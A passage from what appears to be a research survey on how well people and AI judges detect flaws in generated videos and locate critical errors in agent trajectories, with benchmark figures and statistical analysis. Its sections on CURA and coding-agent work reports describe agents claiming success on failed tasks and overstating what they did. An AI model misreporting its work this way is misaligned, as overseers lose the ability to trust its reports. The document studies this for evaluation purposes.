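The wording of the question had little effect, and letting the model reason before answering helped on some sources and hurt on others. Removing the short scene description that accompanied each sequence in the main test had a larger effect. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on dives by 17.2 points to 74.6 percent, just below the lowest human score. Accuracy rose by 7 points on 3D objects and fell by 1 point on traffic. The dive descriptions give facts such as the number of somersaults. They may have led the model to rely less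 on the images, but people saw the same descriptions and did well.

Training helped most. Training the smallest Qwen3-VL on swaps in about 4,000 sequences of 3D objects raised its accuracy on new sequences of the same kind from 49.6 to 96.5 percent. Its accuracy also rose from 44.1 to 68.1 percent on dives and from 50.5 to 63.6 percent on flat shapes, but only from 50.0 to 52.7 percent on traffic. The frames of the simple 3D scenes therefore contained enough information for even a small model to find the swap, but the model had lacked practice at this kind of comparison. The weak result on traffic suggests that practice with one kind of scene doesn't prepare a model for every other kind.

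### Recognising and naming defects

Artifact-Bench, a May 2026 benchmark by Tang and colleagues, comes closer to the work of a video judge. The researchers gave its 1,100 questions, which span three tasks, to 19 models and four human experts. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest overall among the models.

| Task | Questions | Chance | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is this video real or AI-generated? | 500 | 50% | 74.0% | 93.6% |
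| Which of two AI-generated videos is more realistic? | 250 | 50% | 48.6% | 86.4% |
| Which of six listed defects are clearly visible? | 350 | 2 to 17% | 9.8% | 80.3% |
| Overall | 1,100 | 35 to 39% | 47.5% | 87.7% |

Chance in the third task depends on how a model guesses. Six options allow 2⁶ − 1 = 63 different non-empty selections, so choosing one of them at random would be right 1.6 percent of the time. A model that always picked a single option would do better if many questions had only one right answer, and would reach 16.7 percent if all of them did. Gemini's 9.8 percent lies within that range, so it isn't clearly better than guessing. (The figure is an average of three difficulty levels. Counting all questions equally, as the experts' score does, Gemini answered 39 of 350 correctly, or 11.1 percent.)

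All-or-nothing scoring also exaggerates the gap between Gemini and the experts. Suppose an answer counts only if it is right about all six options, and each judgment has the same independent probability, r, of being correct. The expected score is then r⁶. Gemini's score of 9.8 percent corresponds to an r of about 68 percent, and the experts' 80.3 percent to about 96 percent. On these assumptions, Gemini recognised or ruled out individual defects somewhat better than the 50 percent expected from coin flips, but was wrong on about one option in three.

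On the first task, seven of the open models also seem to have called almost every video real, so that their score at each level was just the share of real videos in it. Each got exactly 35.6 percent right at the hardest level, 61 to 64 percent at the middle level and 47 to 49 percent at the easiest. Seven models would be unlikely to agree so closely, or to all find the middle level easiest, if they were telling real videos from fake ones. Each also got about 250 of the 500 videos right overall, which matches the number of real videos in the task. Fu and colleagues found the same tendency in 2025, with one model recognising 98.5 percent of real videos but only 8.9 percent of AI-generated ones.

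In signal detection terms, such a judge has an extremely strict criterion, and its overall accuracy is a poor measure of its sensitivity. It might be able to distinguish the videos at a looser threshold, but we can't tell from these results.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.0 percent on this task, well below GPT-5's 90.7 percent in Fu and colleagues' test, although Gemini 3.1 Pro is the newer model. Much of the difference is probably due to the videos. Fu and colleagues used older generators such as Pika 1.5 and Kling 1.0, while Tang and colleagues used newer ones, including Kling 2.5 and Veo 3, and paired each real video with an AI-generated one of similar content.

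The comparison task matters most for training video generators, because a judge that compares clips can supply the reward. None of the 19 models averaged above 53.1 percent on this task, compared with 86.4 percent for the experts. A generator trained on the models' judgments would receive nearly random feedback about realism, at least for pairs like these.

### Denser sampling

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Moment-Video*, tested directly whether more frames help. Their benchmark asks 1,000 questions about brief events, such as how many times a player hits a ball or which way an object moves after an impact. Only 79 of the videos are AI-generated clips with defects, so the benchmark mainly tests an ability that finding brief defects requires. In a sample of 300 questions, the median event lasted 0.54 seconds. In the version from November 2026, the researchers gave four models the same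 videos at different frame rates:

| Model | 1 per second | 5 per second | 8 per second | 16 per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.3% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 36.2% | 37.0% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 22.8% | 26.4% | 25.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 24.1% | 24.8% | 25.3% | 25.7% |

The Gemini models clearly improved when the frame rate rose from 1 to 5 frames per second, but not when it rose further. The differences of a point or two at higher rates could be due to chance. The smaller Qwen model barely improved.

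For some models, the frame limit also rose from 64 to 128 when the sampling rate was above 1 frame per second, which complicates the comparison, so Liu and colleagues separately analyzed videos short enough to stay under both limits. At 8 frames per second instead of 1, GPT-5.4 improved by 14.7 points, Qwen3.6-27B by 7.5 and Qwen3.5-27B by 0.5, while InternVL3.5-30B fell by 2.5. The limits therefore don't fully explain the variation between models.

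To see how many errors came from missing frames, two annotators checked whether the sampled frames contained enough evidence to answer the 300 questions. The frames adequately showed 42 to 44 percent of the necessary events at 1 frame per second, and 90 to 97 percent at 8 frames per second. The result at 1 frame per second is lower than the 54 percent chance of catching an event of median length at that rate, perhaps because some frames fell within an event but didn't show what had happened.

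Annotators judged that the frames given to four open models at 8 frames per second contained enough evidence to answer 278 to 291 of the 300 questions, but the models answered only 21 to 32 percent of those correctly. So at 1 frame per second, the sampled frames don't adequately show more than half of the events, and at 8 frames per second, most of the remaining errors occur even though the frames contain enough evidence. This fits the TimeCatch results, in which models missed a mismatch even when they received every frame.

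Part of the difficulty is finding the right moment. When asked when the relevant events occurred, three models located all of them in at most 10 percent of questions, although the sampled frames fell within about 97 percent of the events. Two methods that chose frames by their relevance to the question were no better than even spacing, and both covered fewer of the events.

Accuracy fell as videos got longer. The best model in the main test, Seed-2.0-Pro, got more than 41 percent right on videos under 20 seconds, 34 percent on videos of 20 to 60 seconds and 1 of 21 on videos over three minutes. Frame limits probably contribute to such declines. The longest video lasts 560 seconds, so a model that accepts 128 frames receives one every 4.4 seconds, and an event of median length has a 12 percent chance of appearing in at least one of them. The long videos also differed in content from the shorter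 ones, and there were few of them.

Results on the AI-generated clips were inconsistent. When the sampling rate rose from 1 to 8 frames per second, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 36 to 30 correct answers out of 79, while Qwen3.5-9B rose from 8 to 28. With so few clips, it is hard to say whether denser sampling helps more or less with defects than with ordinary events.

Seed-2.0-Pro, from February 2026, scored highest overall, at 39.6 percent, but that score depended on its provider's own video processing. When given at most 64 frames at 1 per second, it scored 24.0 percent, below two smaller Seed models. The newest of the 34 models, DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash from September 2026, scored 22.6 percent at 1 frame per second and 29.0 percent at 8. The test included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 but not their successors, which may do better.

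### Shuffled frames

Shuffling the frames shows whether a model uses their order at all. If its answers stay the same, it is probably relying on what individual frames contain or on what usually happens in such scenes.

Yang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *INFACT*, tested 14 models in this way. They selected questions that depend on the order of events, then shuffled or reversed the frames. Their Temporal Sensitivity Score is

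score = right answers that the model abandons after the change / all its right answers before the change

A score of 0 means the model kept all its right answers after the evidence for them was gone. Many of the open models scored close to 0 on questions about whether someone had performed the steps of a procedure, such as a repair, in the correct order.

Liu and colleagues found more sensitivity to shuffling. It lowered accuracy on *Moment-Video* from 27.3 to 19.4 percent for Qwen3.6-27B, from 24.4 to 19.2 percent for Gemma-4-31B and from 17.8 to 15.4 percent for InternVL3.5-30B. With shuffling, Qwen therefore missed at least 29 percent of the questions it had answered correctly without it, Gemma at least 21 percent and InternVL at least 13 percent.

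The effect of shuffling depends on the question, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Shuffling cut Qwen's accuracy on counting questions from 21.4 to 11.0 percent but barely changed its accuracy on questions about whether something had happened. One frame of a falling ball is enough for a model to report that the ball fell, but the model needs the frames in order to count separate falls.

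The questions about procedures also allow only two answers, correct or incorrect. A model that always gives the same answer is right about some procedures but never changes its answer, so it scores 0. The score could also penalize correct answers. Yang and colleagues made the incorrect procedures by shuffling the steps of real ones. If they shuffled any of these videos again, a perfect judge would still call them incorrect, and the score would count this as insensitivity.

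Unlike either test, TimeCatch measures whether a model can notice the one place where the order is wrong after two frames are swapped and most of the order is left intact. Shuffling a whole video destroys nearly all information about order, so an answer that depended on this information should become less accurate. A model could use order to count falls and still fail to notice that a diver briefly moves upwards. Noticing such brief errors is closer to what a judge needs to do to find relational flaws.

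Neither ability guarantees that a judge will catch the vanishing football. That clip's frames are in the right order, but the number of balls changes for no reason. None of these tests isolates that kind of mismatch, though Artifact-Bench includes it among many other defects.

### Experts and ordinary raters

People outperformed the models by a wide margin in all three benchmarks that tested both, but they worked under better conditions than most raters do. In TimeCatch, they knew exactly which flaw to look for, and the instructions suggested flipping between frames with the arrow keys, which makes a swap much easier to spot. Three people answered each kind of question for each source, so each percentage in the human column is based on only about 40 answers.

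Artifact-Bench's experts also knew that they were looking for defects. Half the videos in the first task were AI-generated and every video in the third task had at least one visible defect, so the experts had reason to expect defects, whereas people miss more targets when targets are rare. The third task also listed six named defects to check, so the experts did not have to think of them. Because other experts had written the answer key and settled disagreements about it, the questions probably over-represent defects that trained people agree on.

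Liu and colleagues' participants were probably more like ordinary viewers. After the researchers excluded 5 of the 20 people for poor-quality responses, the rest got 84.3 percent of answers right, with individual scores from 70 to 95 percent. Although each question told them what to watch for, they got only 66.7 percent right on AI-generated clips, compared with 93.3 percent on animal videos. If the sample was proportional, the lower figure is based on about 24 answers, so it is imprecise, but it suggests that such clips may be hard for people as well.

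These scores show that most of the flaws and events are visible to someone who knows what to look for and can take a second look, but not how many a rater would catch after watching a clip once and scoring it from 1 to 5. Kang and colleagues' crowd workers came closest to that situation, since they watched the whole clip before marking what they had noticed. But nobody knows how many defects their clips contained, so the average of one label per clip can't be turned into a miss rate.

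## How reliably people and models locate errors in agent trajectories

Video judges are tested on whether they can detect a flaw in a clip and locate it, while in studies of agents the task is more often to find which step caused a known failure. Developers need that information to fix the agent, and it could help reviewers who can't read a hundred steps choose which few to read.

### The counterfactual test

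Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave this question a formal definition. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents that take turns on one task, such as answering a question that requires web searches. A mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. The test keeps every step before the mistake, replaces the mistaken action with a correct one and adjusts the later actions so that they are correct too. The critical error is the earliest decisive mistake:

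critical error = min {t : step t is a mistake, and correcting it turns the failure into a success}

Annotators don't rerun the agent. They read the log and judge what would have happened.

In the invented renewal analysis, step 14 passes the test because keeping the incomplete records would have led to the true figure. Step 110 may also pass, if the company would have accepted a claim limited to customers with complete records. If both pass, the rule picks step 14. But an annotator who regards dropping incomplete records as routine would pick step 110, so two careful annotators can agree on everything that happened in the run and still give answers 96 steps apart.

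Taken literally, the test also counts too many errors as decisive. Because it corrects all the later actions, even a mistake that the agent made at step 3 and repaired at step 5 would qualify, and the critical error would nearly always be the first error. Later benchmarks address this in different ways. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) instructs annotators to skip mistakes that the agent later corrected. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires that the correction remove the cause of the failure and make it possible for a competent search to find the right answer. *RECAST* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the system itself continue from the corrected step. Whether an error counts as decisive then depends partly on luck, since an agent may succeed in one rerun and fail in the next.

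An airline case from Qi and colleagues shows how far apart the first, last and critical errors can be. Over 49 steps, a customer-service agent tried to change a reservation for someone with a $200 budget. The researchers' automated method found the first error at step 9, where the agent ignored the hours when the customer wanted to fly. This did no harm because the search still found a suitable flight. The last error came at step 43, when the agent retried a gift card that had already failed.

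Both the method and the human annotators placed the critical error at step 25, where the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight to business class for an extra $152. The arithmetic was right and the price was within the budget, but the airline's rules required the same cabin class on every flight in a reservation. The later payment problems came from trying to carry out this impossible plan. The flaw is relational because it lies in the conflict between step 25 and the instructions at the start.

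### How many steps are wrong

Qi and colleagues also counted the errors around the critical one. Three computer-science students read 50 failed runs, with 1,373 steps in total, from Who&When and another dataset. A step counted as wrong only if all three independently marked it and cited evidence, such as a broken instruction or a contradicted observation. They found 381 wrong steps, an average of 7.6 per run.

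Each run had one critical error, which the source datasets had labelled. Of the other 331 errors, agents later repaired 205 (61.9 percent). Another 104 (31.4 percent) persisted, meaning later steps still relied on them, and 22 (6.6 percent) stayed dormant, neither repaired nor used. In one dormant case, an agent counted four search results as two, but no later step used the count.

So a wrong step that a reviewer spots in a failed run is usually one the agent later corrected. One of the automated methods that Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested is especially likely to flag these corrected errors, because the judge reads one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it finds.

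The students often disagreed about which steps were wrong. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters, was 0.538. With three raters and a yes-or-no label, it equals

kappa = 1 − d / [3p(1 − p)]

Here d is the share of steps on which the raters split, and p is the share of steps an average rater marks as wrong. If the kappa covers all 1,373 steps, it implies that one or two of the three students marked another 450 to 475 steps as wrong, which is more than all three marked unanimously. A less strict rule could therefore have more than doubled the count of errors.

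The three students agreed even less on whether each error was repaired, persistent or dormant, with a kappa of 0.378. Qi and colleagues write that they kept a label only if all three students agreed on it, yet all 331 errors have one. The students must have settled many cases some other way, so the split between the three categories is approximate.

### Agreement on the critical error

For TrajErrBench, a larger benchmark in the same paper, annotators looked only for the critical error. The benchmark has 400 failed customer-service runs, in which agents change flight bookings or retail orders, and 86 failed coding runs. Three people labelled each run, and the step that at least two of them chose became the label. Kappa was 0.91 for the customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 for the coding runs, which averaged 120.

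The second figure leaves out the hardest cases. Three annotators labelled each of 110 coding runs, and the researchers dropped the 24 in which all three chose different steps. In the remaining 86, 66.7 percent of annotator pairs agreed. Each of these runs has either three agreeing pairs or one, so all three annotators chose the same step in 43 runs and only two did in the other 43. Across all 110 runs, all three agreed in 39 percent, only two agreed in 39 percent and none agreed in 22 percent.

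Length is an obvious possible cause, but the two sets also differ in subject and in the agents that produced the runs, and the comparison can't separate these causes. A broken booking rule may be easier to trace to one message than a poor design decision in code. In 41 percent of the coding runs, the critical error was a wrong choice, typically about how to implement something, and an agent can make such a choice gradually over several steps.

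Nearly all the critical errors in TrajErrBench conflict with something elsewhere in the run. In customer service, 52.4 percent conflicted with the task instructions, 46.3 percent with earlier steps, and only 1.3 percent were contradictions within a single step. For coding, the figures were 73.4, 24.1 and 2.5 percent. Annotators agreed only moderately on these categories (kappa of 0.41 and 0.38), though they may have confused the first two with each other more often than with the third. The guidelines also required an explicit mistake with evidence, which favours errors that conflict with something on record. Even so, a reviewer who reads each step on its own would probably miss most of these errors.

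### How well models do

In the same study, from August 2026, Qi and colleagues gave seven models the failed runs, told them only that the runs had failed, and asked them to identify the critical step. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on customer service, identifying the exact step in 52.5 percent of runs. On coding, it tied with Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-235B at 17.4 percent, or 15 of 86 runs. With so few runs, the 95 percent confidence interval around that figure is about 11 to 27 percent, so the ranking of models on coding means little.

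These scores aren't directly comparable with the human agreement, because the annotators had far more help. They knew which changes to the database were missing or which software tests had failed. They also saw the critical steps proposed by three AI models that had the same information. The researchers report how often those proposals matched the final labels, which allows a fairer comparison. The human figures below are calculated from the pairwise agreement, assuming that at least two annotators agreed on every run in the benchmark.

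| Who chose the step | Information | Customer service | Coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average annotator | Failure details and AI proposals | About 96% | About 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Failure details | 76.8% | 31.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Failure details | 64.5% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Failure details | 53.2% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | That the run failed | 52.5% | 17.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | That the run failed | 45.3% | 17.4% |
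| GPT-5.4 | That the run failed | 41.5% | 10.5% |

Every model matched the labels more often when it was told how the run had failed. For GPT-5.4 on coding, the match rate rose from 10.5 to 55.8 percent. Part of this gain may not be real, because annotators who saw a model's proposal may have adopted it. The prompts without failure details also truncated long runs, so the models may not have received every step. The human figures are too high as well, since each annotator's own vote helped decide the label. People still seem clearly better than these models, but by much less than the gap between 83 and 17 percent suggests.

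Newer models have done somewhat better on other sets. Liang and colleagues tested models on 1,243 failed runs by agents that search the web. With simple prompts, GPT-5.5 found the exact step in at most 39.0 percent of runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in at most 32.8 percent. Their method, SearchAuditor, raised GPT-5.5 to 44.9 percent by having a model diagnose each run in three ways and then weigh the diagnoses against the evidence. Jin and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, from July 2026, on Who&When. It found the step in up to 32.0 percent of the short runs, which have at most ten steps, and 19.0 percent of the longer ones. GPT-4o's best scores in 2025 were 25.5 percent on the short runs and 8.8 percent on the longer ones.

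Who&When gives slightly better evidence about length, because a single system produced all of its longer runs. Zhang, Yin and colleagues sorted these runs into five bands, from 5–17 steps to 93–130 steps. Accuracy fell as the runs got longer, and was close to zero for all three of their methods in the longest band. But longer runs may also come from harder tasks, and a random guess is less likely to be right when there are more steps to choose from.

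### When nobody knows whether the run failed

In all of these tests, the judge is told that something went wrong. An overseer who receives a finished analysis usually doesn't know whether anything did, and a judge that always names a step would wrongly flag one in every sound run.

*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) covers 225 runs of agents that monitor industrial equipment, including runs without errors. A person and an AI judge each checked every run for hallucinations, defined as claims or actions that the evidence, the task or the agent's role doesn't support. In one run, a tool that should have looked for anomalies in a chiller's water flow returned nothing, but the next agent reported anomalies. The report looks normal unless the reader remembers the empty result.

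People found hallucinations in 153 of the 224 runs with complete labels. The judge flagged 141 of these, a hit rate of 92 percent. But it flagged 36 of the 71 runs in which people found none, a false-alarm rate of 51 percent, even though its prompt included the expected answer. If only 10 percent of runs had hallucinations, instead of the 68 percent in this set, and both rates stayed the same, about five in six of the judge's flags would be false alarms.

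The judge was also much worse at recognising some kinds of hallucination than others. It identified 78 of 95 cases in which an agent skipped or invented part of a procedure, but only 3 of 17 references to things that didn't exist in earlier steps and 4 of 21 conclusions that didn't follow from their premises. Badave and colleagues attribute the low figures to the need to reason across steps. By their own definitions, though, a skipped procedure takes even more context to detect, so that can't be the whole explanation. Only one person labelled each run, and some of those labels may be wrong too.

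### Where the labels come from

A score for finding errors measures agreement with someone's label, and careful labelling is slow. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent 84 hours on 184 runs, or about 27 minutes per run, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their first answers. The reviewers in the industrial study spent 8 to 12 minutes per run. A failed web search in SearchAuditor's dataset averages 65,100 tokens, or roughly 49,000 words, and would take more than three hours to read at 240 words per minute. Researchers who need many labels therefore use AI to help produce them.

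Reviews that researchers describe as blind may not be fully independent of AI. In the industrial study, the reviewer's file for each run contained the AI judge's verdict, with an instruction to ignore it at first. Reviewers who saw the verdict too early might have agreed with it more often, but reviewers didn't simply copy it, since their kappa with the judge was only 0.456.

Liang and colleagues used AI more openly. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 each run with the correct answer, and it proposed places where the error might be. One of four researchers then checked the proposals and could correct or discard them before setting the label. Only one person labelled each run, so there is no measure of human agreement. The researchers didn't later test Opus 4.6, but they did test the related Claude Opus 4.8. It scored below GPT-5.5, so there is no sign that the labels strongly favoured Opus 4.8.

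They also discarded runs with several independent errors of similar weight, where no single step was to blame. Discarding them makes scoring possible, but it excludes a kind of failure that real reviewers will meet.

Jin and colleagues trained ReCast, a program that ranks the steps of a run by how likely each is to be the critical error, on data that include 1,496 failed runs. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each picked a step as the critical error. The models' votes determined the label in 1,112 runs (74 percent), and people reviewed the other 384.

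The reliability of such votes depends on whether the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges each find the critical step 40 percent of the time, independently. If their wrong answers are spread evenly over 50 other steps, two judges will rarely pick the same wrong step, and about 94 percent of majority labels will be right. If each judge instead picks one tempting wrong step 40 percent of the time and spreads the remaining 20 percent over the others, that wrong step will win a majority as often as the right one, and about half of the majority labels will be wrong.

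The second case is plausible. Liang and colleagues argue that a failure is more visible in its later symptoms, so people or models who read a trajectory only once tend to choose too late a step. In the renewal example, all three judges might name step 110. A program trained on their votes would learn to make the same choice, and a test built from such votes would count that answer as correct and a person's answer of "step 14" as wrong.

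This circularity affects ReCast's training but not all of its tests. On Who&When, which people labeled, Jin and colleagues report that ReCast found the exact step in 45.4 percent of the short runs and 33.3 percent of the longer ones, much more often than GPT-5.6 Luna did. So the AI votes must contain useful information about what people regard as the critical error.

When an error is planted at a known step, no one has to judge where the run went wrong. Who&When Pro, another dataset in the ReCast study, inserts errors into successful runs and keeps only the runs that then fail. GPT-5.6 Luna found 63.6 percent of these errors, about twice its best score on the short Who&When runs. But the runs average only six steps, and a random guess is right about a quarter of the time. An inserted error may also stand out from the agent's own writing. ReCast reached 91.4 percent after training on similar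 runs, and it may have learned partly to recognise the insertions.

Another way to avoid labels is to run something like the counterfactual test. Liang and colleagues took 213 failed runs by the model Kimi-K2.6, cut each one at the step SearchAuditor had named, added its advice and let the agent continue. This led to the right answer in 17.4 percent of runs, compared with 9.4 percent when the agent simply started again. A general reminder to reconsider, placed at the same step, worked in only 5.6 percent, so knowing where to intervene was not enough without good advice. The test can't confirm individual steps, because an agent may go wrong again after a good correction.

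Human labels may also fail to mark where an error began. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude reread 88 runs from Who&When and find where the error first entered. In 37 runs, Claude chose an earlier step than the critical step people had labelled, usually because a plan already contained a wrong assumption that the later step acted on. The two steps matched in 40 runs, and Claude's was later in 11. Where an error entered and which step was critical are different questions, so an earlier origin doesn't prove the human label wrong. No person has checked how reliable Claude's readings are.

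Wang and colleagues raise a more serious doubt about the labels in Who&When. Using a text search, they found that in 26 of the 58 longer runs, a content filter at the model's provider blocked the agent that coordinated the others. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The labels mostly blame some other agent, such as the one that browsed the web. An earlier mistake may still have mattered, but correcting it would not necessarily have kept the filter from blocking the coordinating agent. This makes every score on the longer runs uncertain, including GPT-5.6 Luna's 19.0 percent.

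### Exact steps, spans and shortlists

Exact scoring marks a judge's answer wrong whether it is one step from the error or ninety. A reviewer given an answer one step off would probably still find the error, so some studies also accept nearby answers.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried windows of up to five steps on either side of the label. When GPT-4o read each of the longer runs in one go, its accuracy rose from 4.4 percent for the exact step to 43.1 percent within five steps. Much of that rise comes from the size of the window. In a run of n steps, where n is at least six, a random guess falls within five steps of a random target with probability

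(11n − 30) / n²

If the runs are spread evenly over the five length bands, with typical lengths of 11, 24, 40, 70 and 110 steps, the formula gives an average of 33 percent for guessing. The three methods scored between 33.6 and 43.1 percent, so at this tolerance they were at best moderately better than guessing.

Liang and colleagues instead had the annotator mark the smallest span of the run in which any answer would be defensible. These spans averaged 4.3 messages, in runs that averaged 73. When GPT-5.5 read the whole run at once, it scored 38.3 percent on finding the exact step and 51.9 percent on finding a step within the span. A random guess would land in the span perhaps one time in ten, so the second score reflects skill at finding the right region. That score still depends on one person's view of what is defensible.

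Neither kind of tolerance suits a relational flaw whose two halves are far apart. A span that included both step 14 and step 110 of the renewal analysis would be 97 steps long, so almost any answer would count as correct. A label could list both steps instead, or the judge could give the reviewer a shortlist.

ReCast's results suggest that shortlists of suspect steps could help reviewers. On 85 runs from the TraceElephant dataset, it ranked the labelled step first in 35.7 percent of cases and in its top five in 78.0 percent. The set these runs come from averages 25 candidate steps, and five random picks from 25 would include the labelled step 20 percent of the time. A reviewer would have much less to read with five steps than with 25, but would still have to work out which of the five matters and what it conflicts with.

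### The agent's own account

Asking an agent whether it succeeded is easy but can miss most failures. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent fully solved 290 of 361 tasks, such as editing spreadsheets or changing settings. Of the 71 failed runs, 64 ended with a claim of success, and 61 of those claims mentioned no obstacle. Of the other seven, six reached the step limit and a content filter stopped one. The agent had a special action for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls.

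The agent's claims of success were almost uninformative, because it claimed success in 92 percent of its successful runs and 90 percent of its failed ones. It succeeded in 80.3 percent of all runs and 80.7 percent of those where it claimed success. A weaker agent's claims were more informative, but most were still false. It succeeded in 32.1 percent of all runs and 44.9 percent of those where it claimed success.

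The trajectories often contained warnings that were missing from the closing reports. In 83 percent of the failed runs, the agent's reasoning included phrases such as "not working" or "going in circles", compared with 45 percent of the successful ones. Failed runs were 2.4 times as long, which explains part of the gap. In one run, the agent wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, then reported the task as done. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception. The system could also recognise some impossible tasks. A separate check before the agent started work refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and no feasible ones. The main results come from one system on one set of tasks, so the 90 percent figure may not hold elsewhere.

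Reports by coding agents contain similar overstatements. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 unfaithful claims (69.3 percent of the total) as overstating how far the task had succeeded. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded its work and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request the user wanted updated followed a different branch in another copy of the project.

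## Splitting long outputs into parts that can be checked

Decomposition means splitting a long output into smaller parts or questions, checking each one separately and combining the answers. A reviewer who reads ten steps at a time has less to remember, and a narrow question such as "Does this step break a rule?" leaves less room for the reviewer's own standards than an overall score. The main weakness is that splitting can separate the two steps that together form a relational flaw, so that every part passes a careful check and the flaw is missed.

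### What a cut removes

A run of 120 steps contains 120 × 119 / 2 = 7,140 pairs of steps, and any pair could contain a mismatch. If someone cuts the run into 12 windows of 10 steps, each window contains 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so only 540 pairs, or 7.6 percent, have both steps in the same window. The table compares this with other ways of dividing the same run.

| Way of reading a 120-step run | Steps read, counting repeats | Pairs of steps seen together |
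| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole run at once | 120 | 7,140 (100%) |
| 12 separate windows of 10 | 120 | 540 (7.6%) |
| 23 windows of 10, each overlapping the next by half | 230 | 815 (11.4%) |
| A random half of the steps, read together | 60 | 1,770 (24.8%) |
| Every possible pair of the 12 windows | 1,320 | 7,140 (100%) |

The 7.6 percent is not a detection rate. Mismatches may well be more common between nearby steps, and windows of 10 keep together 91 percent of neighbouring pairs and 52 percent of pairs five steps apart. But no window of 10 can contain two steps ten or more apart, such as steps 14 and 110 of the renewal analysis.

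Reading every pair of windows restores all the comparisons, but it takes 66 checks, and more checks make a false alarm more likely. If each check has an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly flagging sound work, a sound run has a 22 percent chance of at least one false alarm with 12 checks and 74 percent with 66.

### Carrying the instructions into every window

Showing the task instructions with every window is a repair that needs far fewer comparisons. It adds only 120, one for each step, but many serious errors are conflicts between a step and the instructions. In TrajErrBench, collected by Qi and colleagues, 52.4 percent of the critical errors in customer-service runs and 73.4 percent of those in coding runs conflicted with the instructions. A checker who has the instructions could see both sides of many of these conflicts in a single window. Nearly all the other critical errors conflicted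 with earlier steps, and a checker can still miss those when the conflicting steps fall in different windows.

A reviewer who knows the instructions may still miss some conflicts with them. In 9.3 percent of the coding runs, the critical error was that the agent had skipped verification. To establish that the agent never ran any tests, a reviewer has to look at all the windows together, because a single window can only show that it ran none there.

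In the renewal analysis, the benefit would depend on the window. A checker who sees the company's question about "its customers" next to step 14 has a reason to ask whether customers with incomplete records count. Seen next to step 110, the same question makes the flawed answer look right, because the agent reports a figure for all customers, as the company asked.

### Summaries of summaries

A checker needs a record of earlier steps to catch conflicts with them, and a summary is the obvious candidate. OpenAI tested a summary-based method on novels in 2021. It explained that judging a summary of a whole book directly takes a lot of effort because a person would have to read the book.

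In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) divided each book into short passages. A version of GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. Along with each passage, the model received as many summaries of earlier passages as fitted into its limit of 2,048 tokens. People trained the model by writing and choosing between summaries at individual steps. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received for that step, which could itself consist of summaries. Each judgment would have cost over 50 times as much if people had read the whole book.

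Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the finished summaries of it from 1 to 7. Over 5 percent of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15 percent received a 5, but on average they were much worse than human-written summaries. The whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries from any individual stage, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors that build up from one stage to the next. If earlier summaries contain errors, a later summary can match them and still be wrong about the book.

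Details also disappear. Each stage made the text about 5 to 10 times shorter. If a detail has a 50% chance of surviving each stage, it has a one in eight chance of surviving three. Whether it survives depends on how important it looks when the text is shortened, and the details of step 14 don't look important until step 110.

Wu and colleagues give several examples of what such splitting loses. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model's summary described a marriage proposal. In a mystery novel, an early detail may turn out to matter only at the end. Much like gradual drift, love or resentment can build up through many small signs, each too minor to include in a chapter summary.

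### Checking a summary clause by clause

Another early approach splits the output but leaves its source whole. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that 73 percent included no human evaluation of such summaries. It then compared two ways of checking whether a summary is faithful to its source. Raters either scored the whole summary or judged each small unit, often a clause, as supported or unsupported, which gave a score equal to the share of supported units.

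Three people checked each of 120 summaries with each method. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters was 18.5 for whole summaries of short stories and 6.8 for the unit-by-unit method. For biomedical articles, the figures were 11.8 and 7.3. The two methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order.

The lower spread is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because an average of many yes-or-no answers is stable even when raters disagree about the individual answers. Suppose a summary has 25 units and each rater approves a unit with a probability of 80 percent, purely at random. The scores would have a standard deviation of

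√(0.8 × 0.2 / 25) = 0.08

or 8 points, which is close to what Krishna and colleagues measured. For the stories, the whole-summary ratings also came from an earlier study with different raters.

A test with planted errors gives better evidence. Raters checked units from 50 summaries with a planted error and 50 without one, and got 93 percent right, with a kappa of 0.71. Highlighting the relevant sentences in the source did not help, even when the researchers picked them by hand. The hand-picked highlights cut the time per unit from 116 to 60 seconds for the first five units of a summary but made almost no difference overall, probably because raters got to know the source as they worked. Most of the raters who answered a questionnaire said they needed to read the entire source, so the method gave them narrower questions but did little to reduce their reading.

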